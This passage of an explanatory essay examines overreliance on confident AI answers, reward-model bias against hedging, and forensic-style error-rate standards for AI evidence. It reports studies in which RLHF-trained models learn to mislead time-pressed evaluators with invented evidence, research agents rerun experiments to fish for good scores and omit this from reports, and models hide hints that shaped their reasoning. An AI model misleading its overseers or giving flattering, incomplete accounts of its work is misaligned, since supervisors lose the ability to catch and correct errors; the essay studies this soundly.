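The researchers then multiplied these rates by how often the models' emphatic answers were wrong. For GPT-4o, the chance that a user would rely on a wrong emphatic answer was 7% in English and 12% in Japanese. For a small Llama model, the figures were 25% and 55%.

The word "overrely" in the paper's title is a little strong for GPT-4o. Its emphatic answers in English were right 89% of the time, so someone who relied on 66% of them wasn't obviously too trusting, especially if looking things up takes time. The figures also combine error rates on exam questions with reliance on geography questions. The Llama result is more worrying because participants knew only that they were dealing with an AI agent, so they had no way to trust the weaker model less.

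### Medical and legal advice

People also struggle to tell good advice from bad when the subject is their health, where they have more to lose than in a trivia game. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, 300 participants rated answers to medical questions. Some answers came from doctors on an online platform and others from a language model. Physicians had sorted the model's answers into high and low accuracy. Participants couldn't effectively tell which answers were the doctors'. They rated the model's accurate answers highest, and its inaccurate ones about the same as the doctors'.

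*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues, 2024) compared legal advice from ChatGPT and from lawyers. When people didn't know the source, they were more willing to act on ChatGPT's advice. When they did know, they were about equally willing to act on either. The lawyers wrote more words in simpler language, so length can't explain the preference for ChatGPT, though its more complex wording might. Preferring a chatbot's advice isn't necessarily a mistake, since the advice might be better.

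Knowing that advice comes from an AI doesn't reliably make people careful. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on how AI affects people's judgement of themselves, describes an experiment in which this knowledge led people to rely too heavily on the advice in risky decisions, even against their own interests.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), the largest of the medical studies, gave 1,298 people ten medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what they should do. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used any source they liked. The models identified a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the scenarios directly. People using the same models did so less than 35% of the time, which was no better than the control group. Users may have left out symptoms or passed over a correct suggestion,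 but either way their main problem wasn't that they believed everything they read.

OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) reports that OpenAI objected to two studies critical of ChatGPT's medical advice, saying that one didn't reflect how people really use ChatGPT and the other tested an older version. The second objection also applies to most of the experiments on trust, which used models from 2024 or before. Today's models are right more often, so relying on them is more reasonable than it was. But their remaining errors are no easier to spot, and people who rarely see an error may check less.

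There are far fewer studies of jurors and AI evidence. Rogers and Vanderplas (2024), in *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials*, asked mock jurors about testimony in a firearms case, with and without an algorithm that compares bullets. Participants overwhelmingly rated the testimony high for reliability, credibility and scientific quality in every version. Because nearly everyone chose the top of the scale, the study can't show whether the algorithm raised the ratings. Jurors may also respond differently to a chatbot than to a program that only compares bullets.

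### Hedges, numbers, warnings and feedback

If people respond to hedges, models could help by hedging when their confidence is low. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect using the second part of their study, where participants saw "sure" and "not sure" explanations regardless of the model's real confidence. They kept only the responses where the phrase matched that confidence. In these, people's estimates followed the model's accuracy more closely and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

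Their own answers didn't become more accurate, though, which is not very surprising. If a question has four options and the model gives its choice a 40% chance of being right, a user who knows nothing about the subject should still pick it, because no other option looks better. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only if the user can do something else, such as look it up, ask a doctor or wait. Zhou and colleagues' participants usually looked the answer up when the reply was hedged.

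A juror who hears that a model was only 60% sure who the ringleader was can't investigate, but can acquit.

Displaying an AI's confidence as a number can change how confident people are in their own judgements. Koch describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's self-confidence rose and fell with the confidence the AI expressed, and the effect continued after the AI was gone. Feedback during the task reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Someone who consults an overconfident model may therefore repeat its claim to others with more confidence than they had before.

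Warnings about confident eyewitnesses have not worked well. Dodson and Dobolyi cite research by Semmler and colleagues in which a witness's confidence still influenced jurors who had been told to treat it cautiously. The notes to draft Rule 707 suggest that judges could warn jurors not to assume a machine is reliable, but such a warning may not work well either. The small print under a chatbot's answer saying that it can make mistakes is probably even less effective, because it is the same under every answer.

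Feedback on accuracy has the best evidence behind it, but Sah and colleagues' results suggest that it has to be free and automatic. People who must ask for it will ask least often about confident answers. A chatbot could show its error rate on similar questions next to each answer, if someone had measured that rate.

### When people trust too little

Some people make the opposite mistake and reject advice that would have helped them. Koch cites a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, which found that those who overestimated their own ability tended to ignore good recommendations from an AI system. In face matching, people helped by accurate software usually do better than they did alone, but worse than the software would have done alone.

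Relying on a model can also be the right decision. Koch describes two studies by Fernandes and colleagues in which 246 and 452 people worked on logic problems like those in the US law school admission test. In the first study, people with a language model scored about 3 points higher than expected without one, but they still overestimated their own scores by about 4 points.

Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments agreed with the model on 82% of the exam questions. This was mostly sensible, since they answered 45% to 51% of the questions correctly, while people without specialised knowledge had scored about 35% on similar questions in earlier research.

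Participants were fairly good at choosing when to overrule the model. It was right on only 39% of the questions where they did so, compared with about half of all questions. But the answers they gave instead were right only 33% of the time. They had noticed that something was wrong but had no better answer, so a general warning to trust the model less would probably have lowered their scores.

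## Can supervisors catch a confident error?

Supervisors here are the people, and sometimes the AI systems, that judge a model's output to train, approve or correct it. They range from paid raters with a few minutes for each answer to researchers who know the subject well. If a supervisor approves a confident error, the model may learn from the approval and give similar answers to everyone, whereas an error that a user believes usually harms only that user and anyone they tell.

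### How a rater's preference reaches the model

Many developers train their assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Paying people to judge every answer during training would cost too much, so the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score, $r$, and the gap between two scores implies a probability that a rater would prefer the first:

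$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. If raters favour something other than accuracy, this training reinforces it.

*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters penalise admissions of uncertainty, and often choose a confident answer that is slightly wrong over an accurate one that hedges. Zhou and colleagues found a slightly different pattern in the preference data behind one open reward model. Raters chose plain text 9% more often than text with phrases like "I'm certain", but they also chose hedged text 9% less often than plain text. This dislike of hedging doesn't prove the raters were unfair, since a writer who hedges may well have a worse answer.

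An experiment can separate tone from quality better than old preference data can. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told models to answer in either an authoritative tone or a cautious, uncertain one. Paid raters then looked for errors, and the researchers checked some of the same answers more carefully. The raters missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the answer was assertive. They thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers counted fewer, partly because the cautious answers were shorter.

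Other raters scored the answers for overall quality, and these scores had a correlation of 0.68 with how assertive the answers sounded. This correlation alone shows little, because good answers may simply sound more assured. In a related test, refusing to answer lowered the overall score more than any other fault, and much more than a factual error did. Training a model on such scores therefore rewards guessing over refusing to answer.

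Reward models seem to exaggerate these preferences. The one that Zhou and colleagues tested gave plain openings an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. By the formula above, the gap between plain and hedged implies that a rater would prefer the plain version more than 99% of the time, but real raters had only a slight preference. The comparison is rough because the reward model scored only openings, such as "I think it's", while the raters compared whole answers that differed in many other ways.

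More recent reward models have the same fault. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the top scorer on a standard benchmark. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the start of some right and wrong answers. A good reward model should score a wrong answer higher when it is hedged than when it is stated flatly. All five did the opposite. When the right answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

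A language model trained on these scores does better when it drops the hedge, whether its answer is right or wrong. If it drops every hedge, its wording no longer helps a reader tell right answers from wrong ones.

The finished models that Zhou and colleagues studied in 2023 fit this account. Versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 used more hedges than emphatic phrases before RLHF, and more emphatic phrases than hedges after it.

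### Repairing the reward model

Fein and colleagues also tested a repair. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, $\mathbf{h}$, before it computes a score. The researchers averaged these lists over hedged answers and over plain ones, and the difference gave them a direction, $\mathbf{p}$ (scaled to length 1), that stands for hedging. They then subtracted the part of each list that lies along it:

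$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

After this, the reward models gave higher scores to plain answers on questions where they could already distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, and to hedged answers where they couldn't. This is close to what a developer would want, and the method requires no retraining and few labelled examples.

The same method did much less to reduce the tendency to reward answers that agree with the user, so it isn't a general cure. Corrections can also go too far. Developers had trained several of the newer reward models not to favour long answers, and these models gave long answers lower scores even when the answers were right, so a short wrong answer sometimes scored higher than a long correct one.

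### When approval rises and accuracy doesn't

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how well people can judge a model's answers after it has been trained on human feedback.

The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. The first model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Its evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

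For the passages, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on the judgments of people who evaluated arguments about such passages without a time limit, and the other on the general preferences of chatbot users.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, specialised reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
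| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were barely more correct after training than before. With the specialised reward model, the evaluators were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random.

The untrained model's wrong answers were often easy to spot, because its argument might support one answer at the start and the other by the end. The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were consistent, and were supported by text taken out of context or by made-up evidence. After reading some invented economic figures, one evaluator commented that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct", although the evaluator had the passage and could have checked whether the figures were in it.

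Running tests didn't help the programmers catch the trained model's errors either. Wrong programs from the untrained model usually failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but the trained model produced wrong programs that passed every test the evaluator wrote. This happened even though evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding correct answers. Those models became more accurate, and their remaining errors fooled evaluators far less often. The problem therefore came from rewarding approval, not from this kind of training itself.

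The percentages may not apply to today's models, because the study used small models from 2023 and set tight time limits. For the programming task, the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests available instead of using human ratings, because they had noticed that evaluators wrote only two or three simple tests per program. The result is therefore fair evidence of what a weak check does, but less direct evidence of how raters behave. The claim that the problem grows with each round is an inference, because no one trained another reward model on the misled evaluators' judgements.

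More skilled supervisors would probably catch more confident errors, but skill isn't enough. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) warns that even professionals accept wrong answers that sound plausible, especially when they lack time to check.

### AI judges

An AI judge seems well suited to replace a hurried rater because it can read a long passage in seconds. But it may judge its own work too leniently, much as models state higher confidence in an answer when it appears to be theirs.

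*When AI Grades AI* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that more capable ones were no less inclined to favour their own output, and could be more so. This matters because developers tend to choose the most capable model available as the judge.

A model that favours its own work isn't biased if that work is better, as a strong model's often will be. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real work tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees. On tasks like these, a model that ranked its own work above a good employee's would be wrong.

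Using a different company's model as the judge should help, but perhaps not completely. Fein and colleagues found that reward models raise or lower an answer's score according to how closely its style resembles that of particular language models, and their fix didn't work well on this bias. They also cite earlier evidence that reward models rank answers slightly higher when they come from a model built on the same base model as the reward model.

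### What agents report about their own work

An AI agent's report on a week of experiments is harder for a supervisor to check than a single answer, because the report may leave out whatever would make the results look worse.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents had to invent a way of training language models that would match the gains from a recent human invention they had never seen. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

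Both agents reported better results than this. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which can produce a good score by chance. If a useless method's scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points too high on average. Reporting only that run will make the method look successful.

The agents' working transcripts show that both recognised this. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its final report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. Both reports also described the agents' methods at length without disclosing that these had little effect, and barely acknowledged the existing work the agents had drawn on. Owen and Bye note that the reports weren't directly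 untrue. A human expert who ran ten tests and told the court only about the best one could also avoid saying anything directly untrue.

A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored higher by rebuilding part of the human invention, which it had probably read about in training. While working, it searched the code for the invention's name but never mentioned it in its report.

Other confident errors look more like ordinary mistakes. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to run a small pilot study of other models. Astra set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return any answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Anyone who looked at the blank answers would have seen the problem, but someone who read only the findings might have believed them.

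Experts who know the question well can catch weak work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on two research questions that human researchers had already studied but not published. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the human researchers reviewed their papers and firmly rejected both. Few supervisors will know a question that well, though, and checking every result, as Owen and Bye had to, uses up much of the time that an automated researcher is supposed to save.

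### Asking for reasons

Lawyers deal with confident witnesses by questioning them. Supervisors can question an AI as much as they like, although it can't take an oath. The questioning is useful only if the answers help them catch errors.

A supervisor can ask a model why it gave an answer, but its explanation may leave out something that influenced it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, an honest account of its reasoning would mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Both models are now old, but the research agents' reports in 2026 had similar gaps.

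In both cases the missing reason would have made the answer look worse. Stated reasons may be least reliable when the real reasons are damaging, and those are the reasons a cross-examiner most wants to know. Reasons are still useful when a supervisor can check them directly. But the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study had reasons for every answer, and they judged less accurately when the reasons sounded better.

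A supervisor can also ask where the model is unsure. In the puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues, people accepted 59% of the AI's wrong picks. When the researchers added a hedge to every wrong pick and no right ones, people accepted only 34% of the wrong picks and still accepted the right ones about as often as before. Real systems can't identify exactly which picks are wrong. When the hedges were based on the AI's own uncertainty, 69% of the hedged picks were wrong. People accepted 41% of those errors, down from 57%, a drop that could be due to chance. They also accepted only 49% of the right picks that the system hedged by mistake, down from 87%, and accepted the errors it failed to hedge slightly more often than before.

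### Asking again and checking sources

Repeating a question works well against errors that vary between attempts. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had Google's PaLM model solve school maths problems many times and took its most common answer, which raised accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%. The method doesn't catch an error the model makes every time, such as DeepSeek-V3's miscounting of letters. Each attempt also needs a fresh conversation, so that the model doesn't treat the repeated question as criticism.

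Checking sources can catch a persistent error, provided someone does it. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had three minutes to check a long passage, which wasn't enough. Software can confirm that a quotation appears in the source, which would expose an invented statistic but not a real quotation that the model has taken out of context. To catch that, the supervisor has to read the surrounding text or hear from someone with a reason to point out the problem.

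### Setting two models against each other

Debate gives the supervisor a second AI that argues against the first. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two copies of a model, which argued for different answers to a question about a story. The judge couldn't read the story but saw the debaters' quotations from it, and software marked which were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had only the question. When the judges were weaker AI models, accuracy rose from 48% to 76%.

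Much of that gain must come simply from letting judges see parts of the story. A fairer test of the opponent's value compares debate with a single adviser who argues for one answer and is wrong half the time. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) made this comparison with human debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Judges were right 74% of the time with one adviser and 84% of the time with two opposing debaters.

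| What changed | Who judged | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI debaters instead of no help | People who couldn't see the story | 60% | 88% |
| Two AI debaters instead of no help | A weaker AI model that couldn't see the story | 48% | 76% |
| Two human debaters instead of one adviser | People who couldn't see the story | 74% | 84% |
| One AI adviser, after training to win approval (Wen and colleagues) | People with the passage and three minutes | 57.1% | 41.5% |

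Khan and colleagues also found that judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. In the last row of the table, a more persuasive model made judges less accurate. The experiments differ in several ways, but the most likely explanation is that each of Khan's debaters faced an opponent. An opponent who has read the same passage can expose an invented statistic that might otherwise persuade a hurried reader.

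Later work was less encouraging. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks, including maths and programming. Debate again beat a single adviser, but it was clearly better than letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. On the other tasks the results were mixed. Stronger debaters improved the judges' accuracy, but by less than in the earlier study.

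So debate works best when the truth is in a document that one side can quote. That is partly the case in a dispute over who was directing a group when the evidence is 40,000 phone messages. One model could quote messages in which Lewis gives orders, and the other could quote messages in which he takes orders. Debate would help less if both models had learned the same falsehood in training, since neither would have reason to challenge it.

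### Experiments instead of cross-examination

A supervisor can change one fact and question a model again from the beginning, which no cross-examiner can do with a witness. Chen and colleagues compared models' answers with and without a hint and caught models hiding their use of it. They didn't have to trust anything the models said about themselves.

The same approach would work on the phone messages. A tester could swap the names of Lewis and another contact throughout the collection and ask the model again. If it still names Lewis, something about the name is driving the answer, not the content of the messages. The tester could also delete the messages that the model cited as its reasons. If the answer stays the same and the model sounds just as sure, it probably didn't depend on those messages.

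A barrister who suspects a witness of prejudice against Lewis can only ask about it and hope the jury notices a bad answer. The model is easier to examine for prejudice than the witness, as long as the examiner has access to the same version and can afford the runs.

These experiments can show that an AI's answer depends on the wrong thing, but even when the answer depends on the right messages, the AI may have misread them. Measuring how often that happens requires cases where somebody already knows the truth. A rater with three minutes can't do any of this, so a developer might learn more by paying experts to check a small sample of answers thoroughly than by collecting thousands of quick approvals.

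## What a showing of reliability must contain

Testing a model on a thousand questions with known answers can show how often it is wrong. But how far a court can rely on that error rate depends on who chose the questions, what counts as an error and whether the tested model is the one that gave the evidence. Forensic scientists, prosecutors and judges have argued for years about the same issues with human examiners.

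### Why experience and confidence aren't enough

In 2002, FBI scientists used DNA to recheck hairs that the bureau's examiners had matched under a microscope in real cases. In 11% of the matches, the hairs came from different people. The Justice Department and the FBI later reviewed old hair testimony, and their first results showed scientifically invalid statements in more than 95% of the cases where an examiner had testified against the defendant at trial.

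*Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by President Obama's council of science advisers (PCAST), examines methods that compare two samples, such as fingerprints, bullets or hairs, to decide whether they have the same source. It concludes that an expert's confidence, even after long experience, is "no substitute for error rates estimated from relevant studies".

Experience is a poor guide to reliability because forensic examiners seldom learn whether a match in a real case was right. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit once testified that its error rate was one in 11 million, because the bureau knew of one mistake in 11 million identifications. He assumed that the bureau knew of every mistake. A company makes the same assumption when it cites millions of satisfied users as evidence that its chatbot is reliable.

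PCAST set two requirements. "Foundational validity" means that studies have shown the method to be repeatable (the same examiner gets the same result again), reproducible (different examiners get the same result) and accurate, with measured rates for each. "Validity as applied" means that the examiner in the case can use the method reliably, did so and claims no more than the studies support. PCAST matched these requirements to the last two conditions of Rule 702.

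For the model that found a ringleader in 40,000 phone messages, foundational validity means it usually names the right person in similar collections. Validity as applied means the prosecutor used the tested version in the tested way, and the model's past record justifies the word "clearly".

### Examiners as black boxes

A fingerprint examiner relies on judgement that nobody can inspect. PCAST therefore recommended treating examiners as black boxes, which means giving many of them many pairs of samples from known sources and counting how often they are wrong. This approach suits language models, since nobody can inspect their judgement either.

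The table shows how often examiners wrongly declared a match between samples from different sources. It leaves out comparisons they called inconclusive.

| Study | Wrong matches | Error rate | Could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, FBI (2011) | 6 of 3,628 | 0.17% | 1 in 306 |
| Fingerprints, Miami-Dade police (2014) | 42 of 995 | 4.2% | 1 in 18 |
| Firearms, Ames Laboratory (2014) | 22 of 1,443 | 1.5% | 1 in 46 |
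| Firearms, four "closed-set" studies | 2 of 10,207 | 0.02% | 1 in 1,612 |

The Miami-Dade researchers thought 35 of the 42 errors in their study were probably clerical. Without those, the error rate falls to 0.7%. PCAST said researchers shouldn't drop errors after seeing the results, and a clerical error can also lead to a wrongful conviction.

In the Ames study, 5 of the 218 firearms examiners made 20 of the 22 errors, so the average error rate describes hardly any of them. A version of a language model is more like a single examiner, and a tester can test the same version that gave the evidence. But its errors may be concentrated in certain subjects, as the Ames errors were in certain examiners.

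The closed-set studies are the least useful, despite having the most impressive results. Examiners received bullets or cartridge cases along with samples from every gun that could have fired them. They could do well by choosing the closest match each time, and each answer helped with the next, as in a sudoku. In the Ames study, where samples from the right gun were often missing, the error rate was nearly 80 times as high.

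The study of 200 closed cases that a prosecutor might use to validate the phone-message model has the same flaw. Investigators had identified a leader in every case, so a model that always names the busiest contact might score well. A better study would add groups that had no leader. If the model named a leader in 35 out of 100 such groups, its 80% success rate on the other cases would be much less reassuring.

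### What prosecutors and examiners replied

The National District Attorneys Association (2016) wrote to Obama that the report was biased. It pointed out that PCAST's co-chair, Eric Lander, sat on the board of the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, and that the working group included no forensic scientists. The American Congress of Forensic Science Laboratories' *Response to Forensic Science in Federal Criminal Courts* called it "irresponsible and inaccurate" to broadly describe forensic science as lacking validity.

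Complaints about the panel don't change the error rates. The prosecutors' better argument relied on *Kumho Tire*, which lets judges look for a reliable basis in a discipline's knowledge and experience when testimony is technical rather than scientific. They said that comparing bullets is at least partly a technical skill. That may be true, but examiners claim they can tell which gun fired a bullet. That question has a right answer, so researchers can test the claim whether or not the work counts as science.

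The prosecutors also argued that error rates should be left to expert testimony and the jury, but jurors can't weigh an error rate that nobody has measured.

Critics had a point when they accused PCAST of not applying its own criteria to fingerprints. PCAST wanted people with no stake in the result to run or oversee the studies, but it accepted the FBI's study of fingerprint examiners while admitting that the study did not meet this criterion. Like PCAST, judges will probably have to accept good evidence about AI that falls short of the ideal.

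The Justice Department said at first that PCAST had overlooked numerous published studies. PCAST (2017) asked for them, and the department replied that it had none to add. Many forensic organisations also told PCAST that a method could be shown to be valid without testing it in this way, but none identified another way to show it.

In January 2021 the Justice Department published a longer rejection of the criteria, stating that "no single error rate is applicable to all labs, examiners, or cases". This is also true of language models, and it is a reason to measure the rate for the kind of case at hand. Temple Law School's *“Trumpian” Forensics* (2021) criticized the department for also disparaging error-rate studies in general. Democracy Forward's *Request for Correction Under the Information Quality Act* (2021), made on behalf of the Union of Concerned Scientists, asked the department to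 retract the statement.

PCAST had found that firearms analysis fell short because only one suitable study existed, but researchers then carried out more tests. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (2022) reports on 173 examiners who made 8,640 difficult comparisons. It estimates false-match rates of 0.66% for bullets and 0.93% for cartridge cases. Demanding evidence of reliability may keep a method out of court for some years, but it doesn't have to mean banning the method.

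### Applying the draft note to a language model

In its note to the May 2026 draft of Rule 707, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules listed five things a judge would usually consider. They are harder to apply to a language model than to a program that does one job, because an answer depends not just on the model but also on the developer's standing instructions, the user's prompt, the settings, any search tool and the files the model can read.

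A study has to test the whole system, including the person using the model. In the largest of the medical experiments, people using the models did much worse than the models did on their own. Similarly, *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity* (2025) notes that the validity of eyewitness evidence depends on the methods used to collect and interpret a witness's memory.

The committee would have judges ask whether the training data represent the population in the case. That makes sense for a face-recognition program. For a language model, it is more useful to ask whether the test cases represent the material in the case, because few people outside the company know what text the model learned from, and even a complete list wouldn't show how well it understands one group's slang. If the seized messages mix English and Spanish, many of the test messages should too, and the party should report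 the error rate on those separately.

The judge would also ask whether anyone had validated the system in circumstances similar enough to the case. Any change to the version, prompt or tools could make an earlier study out of date, but repeating it after every update would be impractical. A quicker check is to run the new version on 300 of the old test cases and compare its answers with the saved ones. If 6 answers differ, the error rate on the 300 cases can't have changed by more than 2 percentage points, but if 60 differ, the party should do a new study. The tester should also compare the stated confidence, since an update may raise it without changing the answers.

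A search tool can change the answer even when the model stays the same, because the web changes, so the operator should save the pages the tool retrieved. If someone at West Midlands Police had kept the pages behind Copilot's claim about West Ham, a colleague could have checked whether any of them mentioned the match.

The committee's next consideration is what records the system keeps, what it deletes and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. A language model may give different answers to the same prompt, so reproducing its output means running it many times and reporting how often each answer appears. The party should also disclose every attempt it made. If the model names Lewis in one run out of ten on average, a party that runs it ten times has a 65% chance of getting his name at least once, and could then show the court only that answer.

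Companies also retire old versions, which can make a later audit impossible. A party can avoid this by using a model whose weights it can download and keep, or by getting the company to preserve the version until the case is over. (Repeatability doesn't show that an answer is right, since a model can make the same mistake every time.)

Judges would also consider whether people independent of the developer have evaluated the system, and whether such evaluators and the opposing party can get access to it. Access is easier with a public chatbot than with most forensic software, because anyone can open an account. But a police force may use a private version with instructions and databases that outsiders can't see, and tests of the public version may not apply to it.

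Independent testers also need questions whose answers aren't in the model's training data. Newspapers may have reported who led the gangs in the 200 closed cases, and the training data may include those reports. The model could then produce a leader's name without inferring it from the messages. The testers could change the names and other identifying details, or use cases that nobody has written about.

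The last consideration is whether the opponent has received enough information about how and why the system works, including what it would be told about a human expert's conclusion. For a language model, this should include the exact prompt and instructions, the version, the files it read, every answer it gave, and the cases it got wrong in the validation study. The model's own explanation is a poor substitute because models often leave out what influenced them. The opponent also needs to be able to run the same system, with the court protecting any private messages. If the developer won't reveal the model's standing instructions, the judge could reasonably count that against the party that chose the product.

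### How many questions are enough

Suppose a model answers 300 test questions without an error. Its true error rate could still be about 1%, because a model that is wrong 1% of the time has a 4.9% chance of getting 300 questions right in a row. Statisticians usually treat a result as too unlikely only if its chance is below 5%. For $n$ questions and no errors, the highest error rate $u$ that remains plausible comes from:

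$$(1-u)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad u \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

PCAST wanted jurors to hear the upper 95% confidence bound on the error rate along with the measured rate. After 100 tests without an error, for example, an expert should say that the error rate could be as high as 3%, or as high as 26% after only 10 error-free tests.

A larger study can give about the same assurance even if it finds some errors. A model with 5 errors in 1,000 questions has a measured error rate of 0.5% and an upper bound of about 1%, almost the same bound as the model with no errors in 300. The model with 40 wrong names in 200 cases has a measured error rate of 20%, but its true rate could be as high as about 25%.

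These calculations assume that the questions are independent. If a tester writes ten questions about each of 30 cases, one error about a case may make all ten of the model's answers wrong. In the worst case, 300 correct answers would provide no more evidence than 30 independent ones, and the upper bound on the error rate would be 9.5%. Asking one question 300 times shows only how consistently the model answers it.

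It takes very little time to put 300 questions to a model, but it may take investigators months to establish the true answers.

### Counting the answers a model declines

Suppose a model is asked 1,000 questions, answers 600 and gets 30 of those wrong. Its developer could report an error rate of 3%, since it gave 30 wrong answers to 1,000 questions. A critic could say 43%, since it failed to answer 430 correctly. Someone who has received an answer should care most about the share of the model's answers that were wrong, which is 30 out of 600, or 5%.

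Firearms examiners have the same problem with "inconclusive". In the Ames study, they made 2,178 comparisons of samples from different guns. They correctly ruled out a match in 1,421, wrongly declared a match in 22, and called the other 735 inconclusive.

| What counts as an error | Model | Firearms examiners |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | 3% | 1.0% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of answers given | 5% | 1.5% |
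| Wrong answers and declined questions, as a share of all questions | 43% | 34.8% |

*Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* (2023) describes researchers who have calculated error rates both with every inconclusive answer counted as correct and with every one counted as an error. Counting an inconclusive answer as correct makes sense when a bullet is too damaged to show which gun fired it, because an examiner who says so is right. But if the marks on a bullet clearly rule out the defendant's gun, an answer of "inconclusive" is an error that deprives the defendant of evidence that could help clear them.

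*How to make better forensic decisions* (2022) makes a more basic criticism, that examiners can improve their record by answering "inconclusive" more often. An examiner who can give that answer in effect sets two thresholds, declaring a match above the higher one, ruling out a match below the lower one and making no decision in between. The remaining answers look very accurate because the examiner has set aside the hard comparisons.

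*Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* (Swofford, Lund and colleagues, 2024) separates two questions that are often mixed up in this argument: whether the examiner followed the method, and how well the method tells matching samples from non-matching ones. An inconclusive answer can be what the method requires, even if the method isn't very useful. The distinction works well for models too. A study should report how many questions the model got right, got wrong and declined, so that readers can work out whichever rate they need.

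PCAST thought that jurors should hear the error rate among conclusive answers, because those are the ones prosecutors use. It imagined a method that gives 990 inconclusive results, 10 false matches and no correct results. Calling this a 1% error rate would be badly misleading, since every match the method declared was wrong.

The 5% figure applies only if the user accepts the model's refusals. Suppose a prosecutor's model declines to name a ringleader, and the prosecutor tells it to pick the most likely person anyway. If the tester had also required answers to the 400 declined questions, the model might have got 240 of them wrong, which would be an error rate of 60% for answers obtained this way.

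Testers also need to count the questions that produced no usable answer. *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies* deals with examiners who leave some comparisons unanswered. If they mostly skip the hard ones, the published error rate will be too low. A model's missing answers may come from a crash or an output limit rather than a refusal, as in GPT-6 Astra's pilot study. A tester who leaves them out without saying so may be excluding the longest and hardest cases.

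### An error rate for each level of confidence

A single error rate doesn't say how much weight "certain" deserves. Suppose the tester asks the model to label each of its 600 answers "certain", "probable" or "possible", and gets these results:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Wrong | Error rate | Could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 400 | 4 | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| Probable | 150 | 11 | 7.3% | 12% |
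| Possible | 50 | 15 | 30% | 42% |
| All answers | 600 | 30 | 5.0% | 6.7% |

If the court hears only the 5% average, it will overestimate the error rate of "certain" answers by a factor of five and underestimate that of "possible" answers by a factor of six. A model that is wrong 5% of the time at every level of confidence would have the same average.

Reporting each confidence level separately takes a larger study. To show that "certain" answers are wrong no more than about 1% of the time, the tester needs about 300 such answers with no errors. A model that says "certain" on 40% of questions would have to answer about 750 questions to produce that many. With fewer questions, the tester can combine levels, but should decide how before seeing the results.

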